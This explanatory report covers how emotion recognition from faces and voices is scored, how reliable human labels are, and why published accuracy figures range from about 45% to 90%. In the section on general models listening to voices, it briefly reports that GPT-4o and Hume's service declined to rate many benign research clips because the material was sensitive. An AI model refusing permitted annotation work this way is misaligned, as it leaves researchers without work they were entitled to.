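# How accurate and reliable speech and facial emotion recognition is, and why its use on children is contested

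## What do emotion recognition systems do, and how are they scored?

Emotion recognition software infers a person's emotion from a photograph, video or audio recording of their face, voice or body. It outputs a word such as "angry" or a position on a scale, often many times a second. Facial expression recognition assigns a category, such as happy or afraid, to an image or video of a face, and needs only an ordinary camera. Speech emotion recognition analyses how something is said, sometimes together with the words. Its standard applications include call-centre monitoring and voice assistants.

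*Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how emotion recognition moved from features that engineers designed by hand to neural networks that learn their own features, and then to large language models that accept images and sound. These changes took about two decades. The test data has changed much less, and is still mostly recordings that people have labelled. An accuracy score therefore measures how well a system agrees with those labels, and much of the dispute over these systems, including their use on children, is about who did the labelling.

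### What comes out of the software

Most systems choose from a short list of categories, usually starting with the psychologist Paul Ekman's six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Developers nearly always add "neutral" and often add contempt, which makes eight. But there is no standard list, and the 35 collections of recordings in *VoxEmo*, a benchmark for speech emotion recognition (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), each use between three and fourteen categories. Choosing correctly among three categories is much easier than among fourteen, so it is worth checking the length of each list before comparing scores.

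Other systems report a position on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal (some papers call it activation) runs from calm to activated. Excitement and relaxation both have positive valence, but excitement is high in arousal and relaxation is low. Software commonly reports each scale as a number between −1 and 1. Some systems add dominance, a sense of being in control, which helps to separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

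Face software can also report action units, which are individual facial muscle movements rather than emotions. They come from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue psychologists created to describe faces without interpreting them. Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and action unit 26 drops the jaw. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolkit that detects whether each of 18 action units is present and estimates the strength of 14 of them. Anyone with a clear view of the face can check these reports. Checking the label "happy" takes more evidence than the movement itself, because raised lip corners are compatible with joy, politeness and embarrassment.

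### From a face to a label

The software first finds the face in the picture. It then locates landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. OpenAHBU can use 68 points on the flat image or a three-dimensional mesh of 468. The software uses these points to crop and rotate the picture so that every face reaches the next stage at the same size, angle and position. Without this step, tilting the head or moving back from the camera could change the numbers even if the expression stayed the same.

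The next stage converts the pixels of the cropped face into features, which are numbers that should differ between expressions. In early systems, engineers chose what to measure, such as the directions of edges in each small patch of the image. A simple classifier then used those features to label the expression. One example is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates groups of examples. Current systems use neural networks that learn their own features during training. These score better, but people cannot interpret the cues they learn, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge of deep learning in general, so nobody can identify the measurement that led a system to label a face "afraid".

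Finally, a classifier scores each category on its list, and the system reports the one with the highest score. OpenAHBU chooses among eight categories for a single image. A person who is chewing, squinting into the sun or halfway through a word still gets one of the eight labels, unless the developer has added a rule for withholding an answer when the scores are low.

The toolkit's training set for its single-image models pools about 693,000 faces from nine datasets. The largest model, with 305 million adjustable parameters, averaged 76.5% accuracy across the test sets, and one with 4.2 million averaged 75.9%. Because a small model can be nearly as accurate as a large one, labeling a face takes little computing power, which helps explain why such toolkits commonly offer live analysis of a camera feed.

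Software can label each video frame as if it were a separate photograph, or it can give one label to a short clip. With an ordinary camera, the first method produces 20 to 30 labels a second. OpenAHBU uses two-second clips and adds anxiety, helplessness and disappointment to the list of emotions, for a total of eleven categories.

### From a voice to a label

A speech system first cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, typically around 25 milliseconds long, over which the voice is roughly steady. In the older method, the software measures each window's pitch, loudness and balance between low and high frequencies, then summarises those measurements over the clip as averages and spreads. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) traces how the lists of measurements grew unwieldy until researchers settled on compact sets. The best known, eGeMAPS, reduces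 a whole sentence to 88 numbers, which a classifier uses to assign it an emotion. There is still no agreed best set of measurements, which *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) attributes to how much voices vary with the speaker, the words and the speed of talking. For example, a naturally loud, fast talker can resemble an angry one.

Newer systems use a large speech model already trained on many thousands of hours of recordings, mostly without emotion labels. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper appear often in the literature. The model turns each slice of audio into a long vector of numbers. *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) uses wav2vec 2.0 vectors with 768 entries. Taking the mean and spread of each entry over a speech segment gives 1,536 numbers instead of the 88. A small classifier then learns to map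 these numbers to emotions. Because the vectors already contain a lot of information about speech, the classifier can work with fewer labelled examples.

The borrowed features help some outputs more than others. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained the same small network on conventional acoustic measurements and then on WavLM's output. On a test set of podcast speech, agreement with listeners on arousal rose only from 0.62 to 0.66, where 1 would be perfect, while agreement on valence rose from 0.39 to 0.63. A likely reason is that WavLM's features carry some information about the words, which plain pitch and loudness lack. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) describes people as conveying arousal mainly through the sound of the voice and valence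 more through words.

*Tone-Word Conflict* warns that models trained for transcription, such as Whisper, lean towards the literal meaning of what someone says. For example, they could classify "Oh, lovely" as positive even when it is said in a bitter voice.

### Asking a general model

General audio and video language models can now also recognise emotion without emotion-specific training. The user supplies a recording and a written instruction, and the model responds in text with a category, valence and arousal scores, or a paragraph of explanation, depending on the instruction. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) tests both general models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and specialised ones on valence, arousal and dominance.

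*VoxEmo* prompts a model to act as a speech emotion recognition system and to answer in a fixed format with exactly one label from a list. A script then extracts the label from the reply. A reply with no listed label counts as wrong. Optional instructions ask the model to transcribe the words first, describe the pitch and pauses, explain its reasoning, or assign a probability to every label.

The wording of the instruction can change a model's score a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of the instruction on two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. For Qwen2-Audio, the best and worst wordings scored more than 20 points apart out of 100 on 11 of the 35 collections, and 49 points apart on one. Even with the best wording, both models scored below a conventional trained classifier on all 30 collections where a comparison was possible. Extra training on each collection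 raised Qwen2-Audio's score by about 24 points on average. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, with roughly seven billion parameters, so the gap to conventional classifiers may not hold for the strongest current systems. The sensitivity to wording is a more general worry, because a published score for a prompted model reflects both the model and the particular instruction used.

A general-purpose AI model can be told to recognise emotions in a single sentence, whereas building an emotion recogniser used to require a labelled dataset and some engineering. Any product that already sends audio or video to such a model can therefore gain this ability without its makers planning to build it.

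### Whose emotion the label refers to

Suppose a nine-year-old unwraps a birthday jumper from her grandmother. Her father has told her to look pleased, and she tries. Her grandmother sees her eyebrows go up and thinks she is surprised. When asked that evening, the girl says she was disappointed. The intended emotion was happiness, the perceived emotion was surprise and the felt emotion was disappointment. Software that labels a video of the scene "surprised" is correct about the perceived emotion but wrong about the other two, and the video can't be used to determine which of the three should be the standard.

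The kind of emotion label a dataset carries usually depends on how the recordings were made. In acted collections, the label is usually the emotion the actor was told to express. Natural speech has no such instruction, so researchers hire people to listen and judge the emotion. In *VoxEmo*, all seven collections of natural recordings carry perceived labels, while 24 of the 28 acted ones carry only intended labels. Labels of felt emotion are rare. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of just two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own emotions on continuous scales. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) gives three reasons for preferring observers. Recruiting them is easier than collecting honest self-reports, several of them can judge the same moment, and they rely on outward behaviour, which is also all a model can use.

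Emozionalmente, a collection of 6,902 Italian speech clips, can be used to measure how often listeners hear the emotion a speaker intended. In the clips, 431 people act one of seven emotions, and five listeners judged each clip. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single listener's judgement matched the acted emotion 66.4% of the time. Using the most common answer among the five raised the match to 79.1%. Neutral speech was matched most often, at 92%, and fear least often, at 67%. Listeners mostly confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness.

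The researchers then trained classifiers on these clips. Averaged over the seven emotions, the best one identified the acted emotion 82.5% of the time, while the best one trained to predict the listeners' most popular answer was right 74.6% of the time. The first classifier was more accurate than a single human listener, but it had learned from thousands of similar performances labeled with the emotions the actors were told to portray.

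Listeners disagree about which emotion they hear, but datasets usually give each clip one label, so the listeners' votes have to be merged. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, compares the two common ways of doing this. Majority rule accepts a category only if it got more than half of the votes. Plurality rule accepts the category with the most votes and leaves out ties. On MSP-Podcast, a large and widely used set of podcast clips, majority rule discards 44.8% of the clips and plurality rule 19.9%. The discarded clips are the ones that people found hard to label, so a test set without them is easier than ordinary conversation, and scores on it will overstate how well a system handles such conversation. The practice is still routine. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*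 (2025) reports that a recent international challenge used at least five raters per clip and left out of its test every clip on which they failed to agree.

One alternative is to keep the listeners' votes as proportions. If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the label becomes 60% joy and 40% surprise. Giordano and colleagues found that training on these proportions barely changed how often the system's top answer matched the listeners' top answer, but it brought the system's probabilities much closer to the listeners' proportions, especially on ambiguous clips. This output seems more informative when it matters whether people would disagree about a recording, though it is harder to display than a single label.

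### How far the human raters agree

Raw agreement between raters can mislead. Suppose that two people each label 100 clips, that each calls 70 of them neutral, 20 happy and 10 angry, and that they give the same label to 80. Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would already agree on 54 clips (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

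kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Large labelling projects often prefer alpha because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and has versions for continuous scales.

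Alpha for the Italian clips was 0.476, a little under halfway from chance to full agreement. Removing the judgements that listeners flagged for poor sound quality raised it only to 0.501, so bad audio explains little of the disagreement.

Even with a high alpha, the labels may not match what people felt. Five relatives could all agree that the girl with the jumper looked surprised, which would make "surprised" a reliable label for her expression even though she was disappointed.

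### Scoring categories

Accuracy is the share of items for which the system's label matches the reference label. It is easy to inflate when one label is much more common than the others. If 70 of 100 clips are neutral, 20 are happy and 10 are angry, a system that labels every clip "neutral" is 70% accurate but misses every happy and angry clip.

Two other measures reveal this, and both are based on recall, the share of the true cases of a category that the system finds. The always-neutral system has a recall of 100% for neutral and 0% for happy and angry. Unweighted average recall (UAR) gives every category equal weight, so it comes to 33% here, the same as random guessing among three categories would score on average. With eight categories, the same strategy would score 12.5%, so a UAR needs to be compared with the chance level for its number of categories.

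Recall does not account for false alarms. Precision is the share of the system's labels for a category that are correct, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The always-neutral system has 70% precision and 100% recall on neutral, so its F1 for that category is 82%. Its F1 for the other two categories is 0, so its macro-F1, the average over the categories, is 27%. UAR and macro-F1 are useful because they give rare emotions as much weight as common ones.

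Now take a system that is genuinely trying, on the same 100 clips:

| Reference label | System answers neutral | System answers happy | System answers angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (70 clips) | 49 | 7 | 14 |
| Happy (20 clips) | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Angry (10 clips) | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Its accuracy is 71%, one percentage point above the system that did nothing. Its UAR is 73%, and its macro-F1 is 64%. It finds eight of the ten angry clips, but two-thirds of its "angry" labels are wrong (16 of 24).

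Neutral clips are so common that even a modest error rate on them produces enough false alarms to outnumber the few angry clips. If the test had contained equal numbers of each emotion, the same system with the same error rates would have been right on 73% of its anger labels. Research competitions often balance their tests in this way. *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) describes one that ranked entries by macro-F1 on a test set balanced across eight emotions. Balancing is sensible for comparing methods, but emotions are not evenly distributed in daily life, so precision on a rare emotion will usually be much lower in use than on a balanced test.

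The same system can therefore score quite differently on different measures. Mitra and colleagues report a UAR of 0.69 for their WavLM-based classifier on podcast speech, but an F1 score of 0.48 for the same predictions. Terminology also makes comparison harder. In speech papers, "weighted accuracy" often means plain accuracy and "unweighted accuracy" means UAR, while in work on facial video, "weighted average recall" also means plain accuracy.

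These scores also pool clips from many speakers, whereas a system used to observe someone has to work on that one person's voice. When Mitra and colleagues scored each speaker in the podcast test separately, the best system by this measure had an overall UAR of 0.68 but exceeded 0.75 for only about 5% of the speakers. Some of the variation between speakers must be noise, since a speaker may have contributed few clips or shown only a few emotions. Even so, a respectable average is weak evidence that a system works well on any particular person.

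### Scoring continuous scales

Valence and arousal scores are rarely exactly right or wrong, so they need a measure of closeness. The standard one is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). Write r for the ordinary correlation between the predicted and the reference values, s₁ and s₂ for their standard deviations (how widely each set of values spreads), and m₁ and m₂ for their means. Then:

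CCC = (2 × r × s₁ × s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is 1 if the predictions and the reference ratings are identical and 0 if there is no relation between them. Ordinary correlation measures only whether the two rise and fall together, while CCC also drops when the predictions are too flat, too exaggerated, or consistently too high or too low.

If reference valence values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, a system that tracks every rise and fall perfectly but at half the size will produce predictions with the same mean, a standard deviation of 0.2, and an r of 1. The top of the CCC fraction is 2 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the bottom is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.20, so the CCC is 0.8. A system that gets the size right but predicts 0.4 too high throughout has a CCC of 0.32 / 0.48, or about 0.67. Both systems have an ordinary correlation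 of 1.

The half-size system's CCC of 0.8 would be a strong result. The best figure that Mitra and colleagues report for arousal on podcast speech is 0.77. But if a product raises an alert whenever predicted valence falls below −0.6, this system would never trigger it, however miserable the speaker, because its predictions never fall below −0.5 on a scale that ends at −1. Despite its high score, the system would be useless for this product unless someone recalibrated it.

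The same coefficient can compare two sets of human ratings. El-Tawil and colleagues found a CCC of about zero between speakers' ratings of their own arousal and observers' ratings in one collection of monologues. The CCC can be calculated across clips or over time. The podcast figures use one value per clip across thousands of clips, so they show that the system can tell a lively clip from a subdued one, but not that it can follow changes in one person from second to second. Testing that requires time-based measures such as the emotion diarization error rate (EDER), the share of a recording's duration in which a system misses an emotion, reports one that is absent, or mistakes one for another.

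## How often are the labels right for adults, and why do published scores differ so much?

In the largest recent contest on natural speech, the winning system chose the same emotion as the listeners for 43% of the clips, out of eight options. Five open models for labelling faces matched the human label on 44% to 68% of photographs, also out of eight options. Companies and researchers also publish scores close to 90%, and they may be reporting their results honestly. The scores differ mostly because the tests use different recordings.

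### Natural speech

Researchers mostly use MSP-Podcast to test speech emotion recognition on ordinary English conversation. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes its final release, which took ten years to collect. The release contains 409 hours of speech from 6,007 podcasts, cut into 267,905 clips of roughly 3 to 11 seconds. Shorter clips give listeners too little information, and longer ones may contain more than one emotion. At least five people judged each clip. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.41, and on 18% of the clips no single emotion received the most votes.

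In 2021 the team noticed that workers on its crowdsourcing platform were returning random answers, such as a whole batch marked "happy", and suspected bots. It eventually threw out 44,968 judgements and hired students from its own university instead. It screened the students, ranked them every week, and retrained those who disagreed too often with their colleagues. The students supplied about two-thirds of all the judgements.

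Most talk on podcasts is neutral. To find enough anger, fear and disgust, the team ran existing emotion recognisers over millions of candidate clips and sent the listeners the ones that scored highest. It also filtered out music, noise and overlapping voices. Early users worried that this procedure favoured clips that software already found easy, so the team built an extra test set from 117 podcasts, in which listeners labelled every usable clip, emotional or not. Another test set contains exactly 400 clips of each of eight emotions. Busso and colleagues scored the same baseline system, a version of WavLM retrained on the corpus, on all three sets:

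| Test set | Clips | Rater agreement (kappa) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | CCC for valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips that software preselected as emotional | 46,294 | 0.41 | 39% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Clips without preselection | 14,822 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 400 clips of each emotion | 3,200 | 0.51 | 37% | 0.36 | 0.63 |

The system did worst on the speech that nobody had preselected, which is also the closest of the three to everyday talk. Listeners also agreed least on this speech, probably because nearly neutral speech is hard to classify. A program that always answered "neutral" would have been right on at least 46% of these clips, compared with the baseline's 28%. But its macro-F1 would have been below 0.1, and Busso and colleagues trained their baseline in a way that gives rare emotions more weight. If they had trained the same model only for accuracy, they would have published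 a higher accuracy figure.

The main public contest on this corpus was *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, held at a large annual conference on speech technology. Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) ran it and wrote the paper of the same name. It attracted 93 research teams and had two tasks, choosing one of eight emotions and predicting arousal, valence and dominance. The teams received labelled clips for training but only the audio of the 3,200 balanced test clips, and they submitted their answers for scoring.

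*MEDUSA*, by Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025), describes the system that won the first task. The system combines 14 models, most of which use both the sound of the voice and an automatic transcript of the words, and a small final model learns how much weight to give each one. The combined system reached a macro-F1 of 0.432 and an accuracy of 43.2%. Guessing would have given 12.5%, so the system does extract something from a voice, but its label differed from the listeners' on more than half of the clips. Progress has been fairly quick, since the best entry in the 2024 contest, on an earlier version of the same test, had a macro-F1 of about 0.35.

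*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* describes the entry that won the second task. The entry averages the predictions of two models and reached a CCC of 0.68 for arousal, 0.64 for valence and 0.50 for dominance. The arousal and valence scores are good enough to sort a large set of clips roughly from calm to excited or from unpleasant to pleasant. Dominance is harder to predict, and rater disagreement doesn't seem to be the reason, because on the balanced test set the raters agreed about as well on dominance (alpha 0.58) as on valence (0.59) and arousal (0.61).

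### Photographs and videos of faces

AffectNet is a large collection of face photographs from the web, used to train many facial expression models. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five widely used open models on its standard validation set of 4,000 images, mainly to get an adult baseline for testing the same models on children. With eight categories, EmotiEffLib was right on 67.5% of the images, DDAMFN++ on 64.3%, EmoNet on 59.4%, OpenFace 3.0 on 56.2% and LibreFace on 43.6%. All five had trained on other AffectNet images, so they would probably score lower on photographs from a different source.

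Two of the models also estimate valence and arousal, and the ranking changes on these outputs. EmoNet had a CCC of 0.68 for valence and 0.63 for arousal, compared with 0.58 and 0.59 for EmotiEffLib. The best model therefore depends on which output a buyer intends to use.

Published accuracy is often much higher for commercial software. The best-known program in psychology research is FaceReader, made by the Dutch company Noldus, which scores faces on eight expressions. *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software* (Burgess, Culpin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the evidence on its accuracy. In one validation study it identified 88% of expressions correctly, against 85% for human coders, and other studies found between 80% and 89%. But such validation studies have mostly used standardised pictures of textbook expressions. An evaluation of several programs, including FaceReader,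 found that accuracy fell on less standardised images. In another study, of acted expressions filmed in uncontrolled conditions, FaceReader could not classify any expression accurately. Other automated methods reached about 21% accuracy on the same recordings.

Burgess and colleagues then ran their own test on 65 home videos of 27 British parents feeding or playing with their babies, filmed with wearable head cameras. Trained people had already coded the parents' expressions by hand. FaceReader detected a face only about a quarter as often as the human coders did (25.2% for fathers and 24.6% for mothers). Likely causes included poor light and partly hidden faces. FaceReader's output predicted the human codes well for positive expressions and surprise but poorly for negative ones, which is a problem if the software is meant to detect distress.

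Failures to find faces are easy to miss in an accuracy table, because software can't mislabel a face it never detected. Hallmen and colleagues note that their score for LibreFace covers only the 3,974 images, out of 4,000 web photographs, in which it found a face. The effect there is tiny, but in a dim kitchen with a baby in the way, undetected faces can make up most of the data.

### General models listening to voices

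Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) tested general audio models on a harder version of the task in *EMONET-VOICE*, which is unrelated to the EmoNet face model. They had a speech generator play an actor auditioning for a film, with lines meant to evoke one of 40 emotions, including anger, envy, fatigue and concentration. Six people with psychology degrees rated whether a given emotion was absent, mild or intense in each of 12,600 clips.

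Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training for the task, had a correlation of 0.42 with the human ratings, the same as the team's own specialised model. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model reached 0.34, and Hume's commercial emotion service reached 0.23. On a scale from 0 to 10, even the best model was off by 3 points on average. The correlations were highest for teasing, embarrassment and anger, at 0.5 to 0.6 on average, but were close to 0.1 for emotional numbness and concentration.

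GPT-4o declined to rate 28% of the clips and Hume's service 39%, often because the material was sensitive, such as sexual or intoxicated speech, so their correlations aren't entirely comparable with Gemini's. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current general models may well do better. The clips are also synthetic, so a high score shows that a model can recognise emotion in a machine's imitation of an actor, which may not be the same skill as recognising it in a tired person on the phone.

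### How 90% and 45% can both be true

Suppose two teams build the same kind of speech emotion recognition system, one using recordings of actors and the other using podcasts. If the first team also makes a few ordinary choices about which clips to test on, it can report a score of 90% while the second reports 45%. Each of these choices can raise the score on its own.

In acted recordings, an actor who says a neutral sentence angrily usually makes the anger obvious so that listeners will recognize it. Busso and colleagues describe acted emotion as often exaggerated or stereotyped. RAVDESS, one of the most popular collections, contains scripted lines read by 24 professional actors. People also find acted speech easier to label. *EmoTale* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.71 between two annotators of acted Danish speech, compared with 0.41 for the podcasts, though the two projects also used different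 lists of emotions and numbers of raters. Acted collections are still useful for research that needs clean, controlled recordings, and *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) recommends RAVDESS for that reason. But quoting the resulting scores as if they applied to conversation is misleading.

Some tests use the same speakers as the training data. With 24 actors and a random split of the clips, nearly every actor will appear in both sets. The model has then already learned how each actor sounds when calm or furious, so the test measures how well it labels new clips of familiar people, whereas a product mostly has to label strangers. Busso and colleagues therefore had people mark who was speaking in the podcasts, so that they could keep each speaker in only one set. They could not identify everyone and put the unknown speakers in the training data, so a few speakers may still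 be in both.

One result from the 2025 challenge shows how easily models adapt to individual voices. Adding a description of each speaker's voice to the winning attribute system lowered its average CCC on the official test from 0.57 to 0.55. The team believed the model had learned the habits of a few people, because about a quarter of the speakers supplied roughly 80% of the data.

Test sets usually leave out clips on which the raters failed to agree. The challenge test behind the 43% did too, so even that score comes from a somewhat easy selection. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) still drops every podcast clip without a clear majority, although it studies arousal, valence and dominance, which don't need one. Yet these clips are valuable for training. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained on the full spread of votes, including about 20,000 clips without a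 consensus, and found that replacing the votes with single labels lowered macro-F1 by about 8% on average. Chou argues that researchers should also keep every clip and every rating in testing, and proposes a rule for doing so.

Testing on a cleaned set of images can raise a model's score, and EmoNet is the clearest case. This face model's widely cited 75% accuracy on AffectNet comes from a cleaned subset of 2,733 images, as Hallmen and colleagues found. The developers also combined the model's predictions for each photograph and its mirror image. On the full set, without mirroring, EmoNet scored 59.4% and ranked third among the five models above, whereas 75% would have put it first.

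On the cleaned subset, EmoNet labelled about 2,050 of 2,733 images correctly (75%), and on the full set about 2,375. If mirroring made no difference, it labelled only about 325 of the 1,266 removed images correctly (26%). Mirroring probably did help a little, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Some of the removed images surely had bad labels, and it is unfair to mark a model down for disagreeing with those. Others must have been difficult faces of the kind a camera will also capture in real use.

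Scores on podcast speech that look comparable often aren't, because studies use different emotion categories, different mixtures of emotions and different releases of the data. Mitra and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.50, but for six emotions, leaving out fear and disgust. The same WavLM-based system had a CCC for arousal of 0.77 on the test clips of one release of MSP-Podcast and 0.66 on those of a later, larger release. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that placed in the top three. Its accuracy was 57% on development data, where neutral, happy and angry made up more than three-quarters of the clips with one of the eight labels. Its macro-F1 was a little over 0.41 on the balanced challenge test.

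Teams also tend to score higher on data they used to make development decisions. *MEDUSA* had a macro-F1 of 0.47 on a test set the team held back from its own training data, and 0.43 on the official test set. Results from a contest with hidden labels are therefore better evidence than scores developers calculated themselves.

### One experiment where the score depends on the listeners

The Italian study by Giordano and colleagues makes it possible to watch a score rise and fall with human agreement while everything else stays fixed. Each of its 6,902 acted clips has exactly five votes, from a pool of 829 listeners. The 79.1% match between the most common vote and the acted emotion is an average over very different clips:

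| How the five votes fell | Number of clips | Top answer matched the acted emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 1,792 | 100% |
| Four agreed | 1,909 | 87% |
| Three agreed | 2,070 | 66% |
| Tie for first place | 715 | 60% |
| Two agreed, the others all differed | 416 | 48% |

All five listeners agreed on about a quarter of the clips, and on those they always chose the emotion the actor had meant to express. On the rest, the emotion they heard differed from the intended one more often as their agreement fell.

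The researchers trained small classifiers on top of three large speech models, using 4,142 of the clips, and tested them on 1,380 clips from other speakers. Classifiers trained to predict the listeners' top answer were right on 92% of the 381 unanimous test clips, 48% of the 145 ties, and 44% of the 82 clips where the winning answer had only two votes. So one experiment, with one set of models and a fair split of speakers, can produce a score of about 90% or about 45%, depending on which clips are counted. A researcher who kept only the unanimous clips, on the reasonable-sounding ground that those are the ones with reliable labels, would publish the higher score.

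The low score on ties is partly an artefact of the scoring. When two emotions had two votes each, whichever came first in the list of categories was counted as correct. A classifier that identified both emotions but had not learned this rule would be marked right only half the time, even if it matched the listeners' votes by giving the two equal probability.

The classifiers also made mistakes similar to those of human listeners. Their three most frequent confusions, which included joy with surprise, were also the listeners' three most frequent. About seven of the listeners' ten most common confusions were among the classifiers' ten most common. There would be little reason to expect this overlap if the errors came from bad microphones or poor training.

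### How high could a score go?

Schuhmann and colleagues suggest that human agreement may set a practical upper limit on a model's performance, since nobody should expect software to exceed human consensus on a matter of human judgement. This is roughly right, but it depends on what the label records and how many people produced it.

If the label is the emotion an actor was told to perform, it doesn't depend on listeners' judgments, so a model can learn to predict it better than people do. The best Italian classifier was right 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than even the panel's most common answer.

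If the label is what listeners perceived, a limit does exist, because another panel might have given another answer. Take a clip that 60% of all Italians would call joyful and 40% surprised. The best possible answer is "joy". But if five random people vote, joy wins only 68% of the time:

P(at least 3 of 5) = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

A perfect system would therefore score 68% on clips like this one, and a system that scored 90% would have to be lucky or overfitted. On clips where 80% of people would agree, the limit is 94%. Researchers can also raise the limit by paying for more votes per clip. With 25 votes, it would be about 85% on the 60–40 clips.

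A model can match a panel's top answer more often than an individual listener does, because the panel's answer is steadier than any one member's. Based on the vote counts in the table, a randomly chosen listener matched their own panel's top answer about 73% of the time, and that figure is inflated because the listener's own vote helped decide the top answer. The best classifier trained on the panel's answers averaged 74.6% across the seven emotions. On acted Italian speech, software is therefore already about as good as one ordinary listener at predicting what a group of listeners will say. Scores may not improve much further without more votes per clip.

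On podcast speech, by contrast, systems seem to have real room to improve before human disagreement limits them. The raters' kappa on the balanced challenge test was 0.51. If they used the eight emotions about equally often, chance agreement would be 12.5%, which implies that two raters gave the same label to roughly 57% of the clips (0.125 + 0.51 × 0.875). A single rater should match the group's most common label more often than that, while the winning system scored 43%. However, Busso and colleagues retrained the student raters by showing them how others had labelled the same clips. This probably raised both the agreement and the highest score a system could reach, but it also means that the labels partly reflect a convention among several dozen students at one American university.

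The agreement figure from Schuhmann and colleagues, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.14, is much lower and harder to interpret. Alpha measures how far several raters' scores rise and fall together, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is none. In standard test theory, scores with a reliability of 0.14 can't correlate with anything else above about 0.37, the square root of 0.14. Yet three of the models reached correlations of 0.41 or 0.42, so 0.14 probably understates how reliable the ratings were. This may be because two experts rated every clip but a third was normally added only if both had heard the emotion, which made the set of ratings lopsided.

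Their claim that models do best where experts agree most also has a weakness. They cite concentration as an emotion with much human disagreement and poor model scores, but elsewhere they list it among the emotions on which the experts agreed strongly. The experts may have agreed that it was absent from most clips. When ratings hardly vary, a model's predictions have almost nothing to correlate with, so a low score is weak evidence about either the model or the listeners.

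## Can a label for each second be trusted?

A product that draws an emotion curve across a lesson or a phone call needs a new label about every second. The scores above are mostly for one label per clip or photograph, and shorter stretches are harder to label. In a 2026 test on video, a good system chose the right expression from eight options in 58% of frames. On speech, a widely used baseline from 2023 mislabelled about 30% of the recording time, even in short clips that each contained one clear emotion. Averaging neighbouring labels makes the output steadier but only slightly more accurate, because a system that is wrong at one moment is usually still wrong at the next.

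### Why a second is hard to label

One second of speech holds only a few syllables, and acoustic measurements depend heavily on which syllables they are. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, tested this on clinical follow-up calls from an automated voice agent to eye patients. Five of the seven authors work for Ufonia, the company that runs the calls. For each answer at least six seconds long, the researchers computed the 88 eGeMAPS measurements on the whole answer and again on 15 short windows placed at random within it. A stable measurement should have about the same value in all 15 windows.

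The study measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation that comes from differences between answers rather than between windows of one answer. Researchers commonly want at least 0.70. With half-second windows, about the length of a typical one-word answer, none of the 88 measurements reached 0.70 on the clinical calls. Two measurements of how much the voice's resonances vary scored 0.17, so most of their variation came from where the window fell. Average loudness scored 0.76 on acted speech. The variability of one resonance needed about six seconds of speech to become reliable.

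Some of that variation is real, since different vowels have different resonances. But software that labels each half-second separately could easily label a change of vowel as a change of mood. Modern speech models are less prone to this error because they also use the surrounding speech when they process each slice.

A single video frame contains plenty of detail, but people also move their faces to speak, and an emotion classifier has to interpret those movements too. Saying "oh" drops the jaw and rounds the lips, much as surprise does, and saying "cheese" pulls back the lip corners, as a smile does. Speech moves the mouth so regularly that Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues (2026), in *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition*, used mouth movements to detect it. The soundtracks of their videos were often noisy, so they kept a stretch of audio only if the speaker's mouth had been open for long enough.

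Human labels are also less precise at this scale. If a voice warms up over four seconds, nobody can say exactly when it became happy. Wang, Ravanelli and Yacoubi (2023), in *Speech Emotion Diarization*, acknowledge that the boundaries between emotions are sometimes fuzzy even for trained annotators, so they tested only clips with a single emotional event.

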